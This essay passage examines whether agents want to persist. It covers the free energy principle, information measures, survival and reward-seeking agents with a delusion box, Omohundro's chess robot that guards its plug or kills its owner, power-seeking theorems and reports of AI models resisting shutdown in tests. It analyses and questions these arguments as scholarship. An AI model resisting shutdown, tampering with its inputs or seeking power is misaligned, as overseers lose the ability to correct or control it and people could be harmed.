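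The free energy principle reasons in the opposite direction from the persistence thesis, though it looks like a mathematical version of it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) observe that many theories in biology are about what things must do in order to exist. They start instead from the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They call the principle almost tautological and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which we can use to calculate a ball's path once we supply the details, but not to learn how to throw the ball. For an organism, the details are a *generative model*, roughly a specification of what it expects, and a particular model can turn out to be wrong. Persistence is therefore an assumption about which things the principle describes,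 and nobody has derived from the principle that those things want to persist.

### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, we might expect them to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith infers from the room's limited appeal that perception and action must have some further point. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes this argument in order to answer it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark).

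Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as on its sensations. The principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise for an organism with model m, rather than H(s), the raw variety of its sensations, which is low in a dark room. The model includes the organism's body and everything that evolution and learning have built into it. Someone whose model includes daylight and regular meals would find a dark room with no food very surprising, while some animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term has reason to explore, and exploring will lead it out of the room.

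This answers the objection, but only because the model now includes the organism's particular wants from the start. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to dehydration as an example of the "prior beliefs" that natural selection supplies, and most people would call an aversion a want. The principle adds that the organism will act on those wants.

Thornton illustrates the difficulty with four camera robots at a football ground. All four minimise surprise, and each has a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its picture. The first expects ordinary solid objects, so it moves about to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. The second expects pictures made of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth expects roughly what a person would, sees that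 the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. If we know only that a robot minimises surprise, we can't tell which it will do.

Friston answers that selection would favour the one model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark isn't convinced, because many kinds of animal survive for a time in the same wood. Even if Friston is right, his answer is again an ultimate explanation, because it explains why a robot with a certain model exists.

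We could use the same freedom to describe the paperclip machine. Suppose that in its model each extra paperclip multiplies a world's probability by e, up to some very large number of paperclips. The surprise of a world with n paperclips is then a constant minus n, so a world with 100 is ten units less surprising than one with 90. If the model also covers what happens after the machine has gone, the machine minimises expected surprise by accepting erasure. Friston could fairly object that his principle concerns a thing's own states and that an erased machine has none, but then the principle excludes the machine's choice only because it doesn't cover things that cease to exist.

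### Problems in the mathematics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai also questioned whether the derivation works, in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). They went through the 2013 argument step by step and found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. One requires that the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly, and the other requires that they are statistically independent given the blanket. A system can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

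Biehl and colleagues then gave a counterexample to the argument's central lemma, that one can always rewrite the motion of such a system in terms of free energy. They assumed that the guess about the outside depends only on the inside, as the original text suggests. If the guess may also depend on the blanket, one can make the lemma true by defining the guess as the correct answer, but this makes the lemma trivial. Newer versions add a condition that, together with the first definition of a blanket, implies that the sensory states can't directly affect the inside, so it is hard to see why anyone should call them sensory.

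Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle on linear systems with weakly connected parts, which are about the simplest systems that could display it. The conditions needed for it held only in a very narrow range of settings, and those settings required a symmetry between sensing and acting that is highly unusual in living things.

Aguilera and colleagues also found a gap between average and individual behaviour. If half the cars at a crossroads turn left and half turn right, their average heading is straight on, though no car goes that way, and which way a car turns may depend on where it came from. Similarly, the average motion of a system in a given blanket state may point towards lower free energy, but we can't tell from this what a particular system will do next. They say the claim in newer versions of the free energy principle is only that the system performs inference on average,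 which they think still leaves serious problems.

Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the theory's supporters can repair these errors, so the criticisms don't conclusively refute it. They also exempt work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy, as an engineer might when designing one. In that case, minimising free energy may well be the agent's objective, but only because someone chose that objective for it.

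### Whether "as if" is enough

Suppose the mathematics were correct. A marble in a bowl moves as if it wanted to reach the bottom, and it gets there from any starting point, so it passes Armstrong's informal test for a goal. Most of us would ask for more before calling that a goal. A ridge in the bowl will stop the marble, but a thirsty animal that meets a fence looks for a way around it. We can learn what the animal wants by changing what is on the other side.

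The free energy principle doesn't make this distinction. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* presents an imagined critic's objection that if everything from bacteria to candle flames performs inference, the idea has lost its empirical force. Markov blankets don't provide the distinction either. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses them in its own theory of agency, denies that having one makes a system alive or an agent.

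*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) builds on the free energy principle in its proposal to grow AI from many small units. It describes the principle as a mathematical consequence of what it means for a bounded system to keep its identity, "not a goal or reward". In the proposed design, nobody tells the units to minimise free energy, but only those that happen to do so persist.

*The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization* takes the opposite view, drawing on Hegel. It argues that an organism can never finish minimising free energy, because hunger and other kinds of lack always return, so its goal must be to keep the process going. But a process that never ends can still serve another goal. For example, a gardener never finishes weeding, and she may weed only to grow vegetables.

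Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that free energy is related to real motivation, at least in living things. On this account, a living agent has desires because its own physical fluctuations help drive its actions. A digital computer treats such fluctuations as noise, so the "agents" it simulates have no desires. Kiefer admits that this account of life and agency is so minimal that it "seems to rule nothing out", since every physical system fluctuates a little. Yet Kiefer denies that the essence of agency is a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least on a narrow notion of the self. On a wide enough notion, an agent could give up its body, its memories and its present goals and still count as preserving itself. A defender of the persistence thesis would then have to explain what was left to preserve.

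## What "preserving structured information" would mean as a goal

To build an agent whose final goal is to preserve structured information, someone would have to give it a ranking of possible futures, like the ranking R in the archive planner. Ranking futures by how much structured information survives requires deciding how to measure that information, how to add it up over time, and whose information counts. People could reasonably disagree about all of these, and agents built on different answers would often undo one another's work.

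### Measuring information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured how uncertain we are about a message before we receive it. If each possible message x has probability p(x), its *entropy* in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has about 0.08. A file of a million fair tosses has a million bits of entropy, the most a file of that length can have. English text of the same length has far less because we can often guess the next letter. Entropy depends on what else the message might have been, so we can't say how much entropy an encyclopedia on a disk has until we specify what else the disk could have held.

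It is also unclear whether the agent should want entropy to be high or low. Engineers associate high entropy with more information, whereas physicists associate low entropy with order. An agent that wanted high entropy would fill its disks with random bits, and one that wanted low entropy might maintain a perfect crystal near absolute zero.

*Kolmogorov complexity* applies to a single object and needs no probabilities:

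K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x

A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a short program can print "1" ten thousand times. So does a long run of the digits of pi. A typical random string has no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full, so its complexity is about equal to its length. Nobody can compute K in general. As *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) notes, we can get only upper bounds, which we improve by finding shorter programs. An agent that wanted to store as much complexity as possible would overwrite an encyclopedia with noise, because noise is harder to compress than text.

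In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring the program's running time instead of its length. Roughly, an object's *logical depth* is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program. Noise has little depth because the program only has to copy it out, and a string of 10,000 ones has little because printing it is quick. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) contrasts a random string with one that describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof would be much harder to construct, even if both strings were the same length.

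This rough definition is fragile. The shortest program might run for a thousand years while another, three bits longer, finishes in a second. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) follows Bennett through several attempts to fix this. He ended up with a definition that has a margin s:

depth of x at margin s = least running time of any program that prints x and that nobody could shorten by more than s bits

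The blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that depth also obeys a *slow growth law*, which says that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. An agent that valued depth would have a reason not to burn down an old forest, since it couldn't quickly make anything as deep. But it could also run long calculations and store the results, and nobody knows whether the forest would be deeper than those.

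Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, use a measure called *functional information*. We choose a function, such as gripping a particular molecule, and a level of performance E. If F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements of the parts that perform at least that well, then

functional information = −log2 F(E)

For example, a strand of RNA ten letters long has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If 1,024 of them bind to the molecule well enough, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. If only one does, it is 20 bits, the maximum. If any binding counts, however weak, every sequence qualifies and the functional information is zero.

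Functional information can be measured only for a specified function. Wong and colleagues point out that an enzyme may score high for one reaction and zero, or close to zero, for most others. They also admit that we can't yet calculate the measure for most systems of interest, because we would have to know how well every possible arrangement works. The function that designers specified would mainly determine what an agent with this goal protected.

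### What a system needs to know

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose the measure closest to the persistence thesis in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing. Unlike theories that explain the frog's signal by its evolutionary history, theirs depends only on what the information does for the system now, so it also applies to machines and rocks.

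Their test is to scramble the information a system has about its surroundings and see whether the system becomes less likely to last. Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we move each bird to a random part of the forest, its memories no longer match the hiding places, and it is more likely to starve within the year. Rocks swapped between fields last as long as before, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would do about as well over the next hour. The birds therefore have a lot of useful information about their surroundings, and the rocks and hurricanes have very little.

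To make this exact, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. They also need a *viability function* V, which measures how well the system is holding together at the end of some chosen period. They choose

V = −(entropy of the system's state)

value of the information = V if we leave the system alone − V if we scramble what it knows

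semantic information = the least mutual information that leaves V unchanged

They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a row of five squares, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which gives it log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one square of itself, so it can eat without moving if the food is on any of the three middle squares. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the middle. That takes about 1.37 bits, and scrambling the rest does no harm.

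Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer semantic information as a measure, not a goal. It would be a strange goal, because an agent that wanted as much of it as possible should make its own life harder. A bird with a full bowl in front of it doesn't need to remember anything. The simulated agent might need all 2.32 bits if it had to stand on the exact square to eat.

An agent that instead tried to maximise V would succeed most fully when the system was certain to be in one particular state, and a crystal comes closer to this than any living cell. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can keep its entropy low while losing its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system stays within the set of states in which it can maintain itself. This is closer to what we mean by staying alive, but nobody can yet specify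 that set even for a bacterium.

### Ranking a bacterium against a box set

The 2019 comment that proposed this goal for AI compared a high-definition box set of *Happy Days* with a drive holding Wikipedia. We can add a disk of random data and a living *E. coli* bacterium. Suppose the box set and the random data each take up 200 gigabytes, and Wikipedia's text takes up 20.

| Measure | Likely order, highest first | What the order depends on |
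|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Random data, box set, encyclopedia, bacterium | The probabilities we assign before looking, and describing the bacterium by its genome |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Random data, box set, encyclopedia, bacterium | Describing the bacterium by its genome |
| Logical depth | Bacterium, then the encyclopedia and box set in unknown order, then random data | Allowing for length, and a guess that life is deep |
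| Functional information | None until someone names a function | The function and the level of performance |
| Semantic information | Bacterium, with the others tied near zero | Treating each disk as a system on its own |

The bacterium ranks last in complexity because its genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, which take up just over a megabyte at two bits each. But describing the positions of the roughly 100 billion atoms in its body, at 20 bits each, would take about 250 gigabytes, more than the box set needs.

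Its first place for depth is uncertain. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* calls life "presumably" the prime example of great depth, and the qualification is necessary because nobody can compute the depth of a bacterium. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, which is to time how long a compressed file takes to decompress. This works for images and text but can't measure how long a cell takes to evolve.

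The encyclopedia has the most functional information if the function is teaching someone to mend a pump, and the bacterium has the most if the function is multiplying in sugar water. Random data can also have the most, since every bit of a random file is needed if the file is the only key that unlocks an encrypted archive.

We might try to compare objects fairly by scoring each on the functional information it takes to be what it is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms of an *E. coli* makes a living one. If all the arrangements are equally likely, being a living *E. coli* takes 46 million bits of functional information, or less than six megabytes. Being a box set that plays every episode of *Happy Days* without a visible error would take far more, so by this test an agent that could save only one should save the box set.

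Measuring every system by survival doesn't settle how to rank them either. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Heylighen's example of one system that can survive situations A, B and C and another that can survive C, D and E. Neither is fitter overall, though a system that could survive all five would be fitter than both.

The encyclopedia scores low on semantic information because its knowledge of the world doesn't help the disk last. The disk burns as easily as a blank one, even if it holds articles about fire. If the system is instead a whole town, including the people who read the encyclopedia, the pages on medicine and pumps may do a lot to help the town survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice of system to the scientist, though they suggest looking for the boundaries and timescales that give the most semantic information.

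### Adding up over time

Suppose an agent has settled on a unit of information and has to choose between two plans for the next 1,000 years. Plan X keeps 1 unit safe for certain. Plan Y keeps 100 units in a vault that has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each century, and we count only the centuries it survives. The expected totals are

plan X: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 unit-years

plan Y: 100 × 100 × (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) ≈ 9,990 unit-years

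By this count, plan Y is almost ten times better. But the chance that the vault survives all ten centuries is only 1 in 1,024, so plan Y leaves about a tenth of a unit on average. An agent that cared only about what was left at the end would choose plan X.

The choice also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Plan Y can never yield more than 10,000 unit-years in total, so plan X would overtake it if it stayed certain for more than 10,000 years. An agent that always looked just one century ahead would compare 5,000 unit-years with 100 and choose plan Y. If it faced the same choice after each century, it would choose plan Y every time and would almost certainly lose everything within the 1,000 years.

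If the agent looks ahead without limit, a plan with any chance of preserving information forever has an infinite expected total. The agent would then give up any finite amount of information for the smallest chance of preserving some forever, and couldn't use expected totals to choose between two plans that both had such a chance.

Keeping copies makes the choice easier. Suppose that instead of putting 100 different units in one vault, the agent puts a copy of the same 10 units in each of ten vaults, and the surviving vaults replace the lost copies after each century. If the vaults fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in a given century is 1/1,024. The 10 units then have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and the expected total, counting each unit once, is about 9,950 unit-years. The agent gives up very little of the expected total and makes the units it keeps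 much safer, but it must discard 90 of the 100 units at the start.

### Whose information counts

If each copy counts separately, the expected total rises to nearly 50,000 unit-years. The agent would then do just as well storing one unit a hundred times, so it would have no reason to keep a varied library. Variety matters again if copies are valuable only as protection against loss. Bennett thinks complexity works more like this second case. Putting the first bacterium into a bottle of sterile nutrient adds a great deal of complexity, but the bacteria that then multiply to fill the bottle add hardly any more.

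The agent also needs to know whose information to preserve. Suppose a data centre is on fire and there is time to save one disk. One disk holds the agent's own program, which is also running safely in another city. Another holds the design of a better successor. A third holds the only records of a town. An agent that values only this running copy of itself saves its own disk. An agent that values its program wherever it runs can ignore that disk, because the other city has a copy. It also has no reason to prefer either of the other two disks. An agent that values its lineage saves the successor, and one that values everyone's information probably saves the town's records.

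An agent that values a lineage also has to decide how much change to allow. If each version of a program keeps 99 per cent of the previous version's code, less than 1 per cent of the original is likely to remain after 500 versions. An agent could accept every upgrade as a small change and end up preserving almost nothing of what it started with. It could avoid this by refusing upgrades, but then it might not last long among agents that accepted them.

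Counting everyone's information avoids favouring the agent, but it gives the agent a reason to preserve things that most people want to be rid of. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Because the virus is a highly organised pattern, an impartial preserver of information would want to keep it, though the published genome might be enough.

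### The survival agent

The narrowest choice of beneficiary is the agent's own original code. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described a *survival agent* that values nothing else. Their agents are idealised planners based on AIXI, but their programs are stored in the world, where other things can read and rewrite them. The survival agent scores each moment as follows:

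utility = 1 if its current code is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected total over a fixed number of future steps. Under this rule, an improved version of its program is worth no more than a blank disk, so the agent would resist repair as firmly as deletion.

A survival agent has some reason to learn about the world, because understanding dangers helps it avoid them. But Ring and Orseau argue that in some worlds it will stop exploring for good. Suppose one of two buttons deletes the agent's program for a moment and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it will never press that button again. If the button later becomes harmless, or even reveals how to escape a new danger, the agent won't find out. This agent might settle in the dark room, the outcome Friston had to argue his own principle doesn't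 imply.

The 2019 commenter wanted an AI to collect information as well as preserve it. Ring and Orseau also describe a *knowledge-seeking agent*, which tries to rule out as many theories of its world as possible. It protects its own program, because a damaged program would choose worse experiments, but staying intact doesn't achieve its goal by itself. Unlike the survival agent, it has a reason to press an unfamiliar button just to learn what happens. But it prefers whatever it can't predict, including noise, so it might watch dice forever if their rolls were truly random. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a version in 2013 that doesn't count noise as information.

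Ring and Orseau also argue that a reward-seeking agent can end up behaving like the survival agent. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. They calculate that an agent that expects to average half the maximum without the box will start using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. After that, only a change to its code can reduce its reward, so it guards its code. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent and the best survival agent behave identically in a simplified case where the only alternative program sets the reward to zero.

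The two agents still have different final goals, because one guards its code to get the reward and the other guards its code as an end in itself. The argument is also informal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the box are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs.

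### An ethics of information

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has built an ethical theory on something like the impartial version of the goal. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he treats everything that exists as an informational object and calls the whole collection the *infosphere*. He holds that each object has some moral worth simply because it exists, though this worth may be very small and other considerations can override it. He uses "entropy" to mean the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of these objects, which is different from entropy in Shannon's theory or in physics. He argues that we ought not to cause entropy, and that we ought to prevent it, remove it, and help informational objects and the infosphere flourish.

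Floridi thinks of this as extending environmental ethics. Some environmentalists hold that everything alive deserves respect, whether or not it can suffer. Floridi goes further and says that existence is more basic than life, and entropy more basic than suffering, so a mountain and a dead language also deserve some respect. His view is about what agents *ought* to do, so he doesn't need the persistence thesis. If every agent already had the infosphere's persistence as its final goal, there would be little point in urging anyone to adopt it.

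His theory has an easy answer to the smallpox problem: the virus has minimal worth, and the worth of people overrides it. But this answer requires a way of weighing informational objects against each other, and the bare idea that they all have some worth doesn't provide one. The philosopher Philip Brey objected in 2008 that Floridi had not made a convincing case that everything that exists has intrinsic worth. Brey suggested that we should respect many inanimate things because of what they mean or could mean to people. On his version, we would protect the last recordings of a dead language for the sake of people who might care about them, and an AI that followed it would have to care about people first.

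### Would it keep people alive?

The 2019 commenter hoped that an AI whose goal was to collect and preserve information would see people as allies. Whether it would keep them alive depends largely on whether a record of a person would serve that goal as well as the living person.

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways of lasting. A mineral has *static persistence*, which means it stays as it is because nothing easily turns it into something more stable. A star or an animal has *dynamic persistence*, which means a process continues while the matter in it comes and goes. A record of a person can have static persistence, but a living person has only dynamic persistence.

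Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth are properties of a description, so a complete record of a person would score as high as the person and wouldn't have to be kept alive. An AI that used either measure would have no objection to letting people die once it had scanned them completely. It might not even need many scans. If people are as alike as Bennett's bacteria, eight billion of them may score only a little higher than a few thousand.

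For now, an AI with the goal of preserving what is in our heads would have to keep us alive, because a digital copy would take too much storage. Researchers at Harvard and Google who mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue needed about 1.4 petabytes for the images. A whole brain is about a million times larger, so at that rate it would fill some 70 million disks of 20 terabytes each. A living body maintains the original brain on about 100 watts. Once someone found a much more compact way to store the information, the AI would no longer have this reason to keep us alive. Even before then, it could keep people sedated if that didn't damage their memories.

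Functional information could favour living people if the designers chose a function that only living people can perform. Holding a conversation wouldn't be enough, since a machine can do that. The function might have to be something like enjoying one's life, and then the enjoyment, rather than the information, would protect people.

Semantic information leads to different problems. If the system is the AI itself, its knowledge of people matters only while they can help or harm it. If each person is a system whose viability the AI must maintain, the AI has to keep each of us in existence. But when viability means low entropy, a person who stays in one room and eats the same meals is more viable than one who travels, and a frozen person is more viable than either.

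Even a measure more favorable to people would conflict with how they live. We forget things, change our minds and let old customs die out. An AI that counted every lost memory as damage would have a reason to stop us from changing, or at least to store a copy of us every night and treat the copy as the part that mattered.

An AI that also had the goal of *collecting* information would have somewhat more reason to keep humans alive, because living people produce new information and a record of them doesn't. In 2023 Elon Musk argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because we are an interesting part of it. But war and disease also produce information, and a curious AI might want to see how we cope with them. It could also find a more interesting use for our atoms, or learn to predict us well enough to lose interest.

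A cautious AI offers the best hope of safety. As far as anyone knows, we can't turn a record back into a living person, but we can record a living person later. An AI unsure which measure was right would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, in case life turned out to matter. This is a good reason not to kill people hastily, but it isn't a reason to let them take risks, run their own affairs or switch the AI off. An AI that cared most about what was left after 1,000 years might regard free people with nuclear weapons as the greatest danger to its archive. Its makers could also give weight to people's freedom and happiness, but these would be further final goals, and the AI would sometimes have to give up information for them.

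## How far survival is a means to other goals

An AI that wanted only to preserve information would have a reason to protect itself, since perhaps nobody else would look after the archive as well. A machine that wanted only to win at chess would have a similar reason. If this is true of most goals, almost any capable agent will protect itself, whatever its final goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) uses this argument to explain why some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, without appealing to a survival instinct. The strength of the explanation depends on how many goals survival serves and how much it helps them.

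### The chess robot

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) gives the classic version of the argument, which he repeated in a talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best, however engineers built it.
2. Some of these actions change the system itself. A better algorithm would improve every later game, but a mistake that altered its goal could ruin them all. The system will therefore study its own design and work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.
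3. It will also get rid of inconsistent preferences, because others could exploit them. Evolution and economic competition remove only the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting, but a system that can inspect itself can remove the rest too. It ends up behaving as if it gave every outcome a score and maximised the expected score.
4. A robot without power wins no games, so it gives a very low score to any future in which its owner has unplugged it.
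5. It will therefore try to stop its owner from unplugging it, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

The last two steps are simple enough that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew explained them to friends, according to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016). The third step is less secure. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney doubts that pressure against exploitable agents would leave only those that maximise an expected score. But an agent can recognise that it needs electricity to play chess without being perfectly consistent.

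The argument also depends on what would replace the robot, as it did for the paperclip machine that accepted erasure. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it. It could remove the danger by guarding the plug, but this would take time, so it would win 10 fewer games.

guard the plug: 1,000 − 10 = 990

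leave it alone: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

The robot guards the plug. Now suppose the owner would replace it with another robot that would win 995 games.

leave it alone: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 995 = 997.5

The robot has the same goal and faces the same danger as before, but it no longer tries to prevent being unplugged. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* therefore bases the case for self-preservation on the claim that an advanced AI will *probably* be the best entity to achieve its goals. It mentions an exception in which a weaker AI destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can act.

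*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) also allows for replacements. Omohundro expects systems to copy themselves, or build other agents that share their goals, and to spread these over different places so that losing one matters less. He thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. The same kind of doubt led the paperclip machine to require more than 112.5 paperclips from its replacement. Such doubt makes self-preservation more common, but better evidence about the replacement could remove it.

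Omohundro also concludes that if the owner is likely to keep trying to unplug the robot, the robot has a reason to kill him, and its goal of winning at chess gives it no reason not to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help achieve one of its goals, since agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. A surgeon could fund her research by robbing a bank, but she also wants to stay out of prison and avoid frightening people. The chess robot has no competing goals only because Omohundro gave it a single goal. So his argument leads us to expect a great many agents to take precautions that require little sacrifice of their other goals, but only agents that care about little else to take ruthless ones.

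### A fork with four outcomes

Omohundro considers one goal and finds that survival serves it. To find out whether survival serves *most* goals, we need some way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the first formal theory of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

The idea is easiest to see in a very small world. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can choose among three lasting outcomes, say running a library, a factory or a garden forever. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes, shutdown included, independently from the same distribution. For instance, every number between 0 and 1 might be equally likely. The highest value is then equally likely to fall on any of the four:

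chance that shutdown is best = 1/4

chance that the best policy avoids shutdown = 3/4

If there were 99 lasting outcomes on the right instead of three, the best policy would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100. This result does not depend on a wish to survive. Shutdown gets its value in the same way as the library does, and it is usually not the best outcome because it is only one of several.

Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that the values are drawn at random. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, shutdown gets the 10, and in the other 18 the agent does better by going right. The theorem extends this to much larger worlds, where avoiding shutdown is best under at least as many assignments as shutdown is, whatever the values.

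They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player from the left, going left leads to a "game over" screen, while going elsewhere keeps thousands of other lasting outcomes available. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

### What the result depends on

One assumption of the theorem about shutdown is that the agent is extremely far-sighted. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only lasting outcomes matter. An agent at the fork that looked just one step ahead would compare the value of being shut down with the value of the first state on the right-hand path. If we drew these two values from the same distribution, it would choose shutdown half the time.

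The result also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. In the small case, shutdown counts as one outcome, but the world goes on after the agent stops, and the agent may prefer some futures to others. Suppose the agent could leave the library open, closed or sold by choosing how to shut down. There would then be three lasting outcomes with shutdown and three without, and with random values the best policy would avoid shutdown only half the time. So the case for survival is stronger if the agent can bring about more outcomes by continuing to run than by choosing how to shut down. This is usually true, but it depends on the agent's situation and doesn't follow from the theorem.

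Counting every rearrangement of the values equally is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent's goal, but engineers choose goals deliberately. If they want a machine that accepts shutdown, they will look for one of the 6 arrangements that lead to that behavior and ignore the other 18. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

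Finally, the theorem applies to an agent that can observe its finite world completely and always follows the best policy. In most real tasks, the agent can't observe everything, and the policies machines learn are rarely the best possible. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Even within these assumptions, power isn't always worth having. The power of a position here means how well an agent could do from there, on average over many possible goals. In one example, one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with a power of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. An average can be high because a few goals benefit a lot, even if most agents would do better with the other action.

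Later work has relaxed the assumption of a perfect policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from the best policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further extensions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covered a broad class of decision-makers whose goals someone could change by adjusting their parameters. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that an agent which has learned some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results describe tendencies across a range of goals, so we can't use them to predict what a particular agent will do. Turner has also argued that trained policies don't aim at reward, which makes it harder to apply theorems about reward functions to them.

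### When an agent would rather stop

An agent has a reason to end its own existence if its goal makes every available future worse than no future. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that a small change can be enough to give a self-preserving agent such a reason. They studied AIXI, an idealized reward-collecting agent, and a variant that knows its environment from the start.

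The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die and observe nothing more. Futures that the agent won't observe add nothing to its expected total reward, so it behaves as if it would receive a reward of 0 at every step after death, although nobody wrote this into its goal.

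Suppose the agent can end now or continue for ten steps and receive a reward of 0.3 at each step. Then suppose its makers subtract 1 from every reward.

original rewards: continuing = 10 × 0.3 = 3, ending = 0

after subtracting 1: continuing = 10 × (−0.7) = −7, ending = 0

At first the agent continues, but after the change it prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as a positive reward is available. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can.

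Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what a planner chooses, because the reward for death falls by as much as the others. In the example, ending would then give −1 on each of ten steps, a total of −10, and the planner would still continue. The subtraction does affect AIXI, because its implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards fall.

This is a problem for the persistence thesis. The agent predicts and plans as well after the change as before, so if survival had been its final goal, subtracting 1 from its rewards shouldn't have made it prefer death. Nobody could build these agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. But even apart from AIXI, whether survival is useful depends on the goal. A machine whose goal is to make as little noise as possible does best by switching itself off, while one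 whose goal is to keep the whole town quiet may need to stay on to quieten the neighbours.

Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that actions it hasn't tried would kill it. An agent like this would see little need for new precautions, but it might keep up old ones because it believes that stopping could kill it.

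### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list of convergent means. He imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices its rationality makes more likely. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation.

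To see why, suppose going right at the fork led only to permanent storage in a locked room, instead of to a choice among three outcomes. If we draw the values of storage and shutdown from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even though it continues to exist in storage. Survival by itself therefore has no advantage under a random draw. When going right leads to three outcomes, survival has an advantage because it gives the agent a choice, which fits Gallow's third bias. His result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem is about options, and that survival matters only because an agent that has been shut down has no options.

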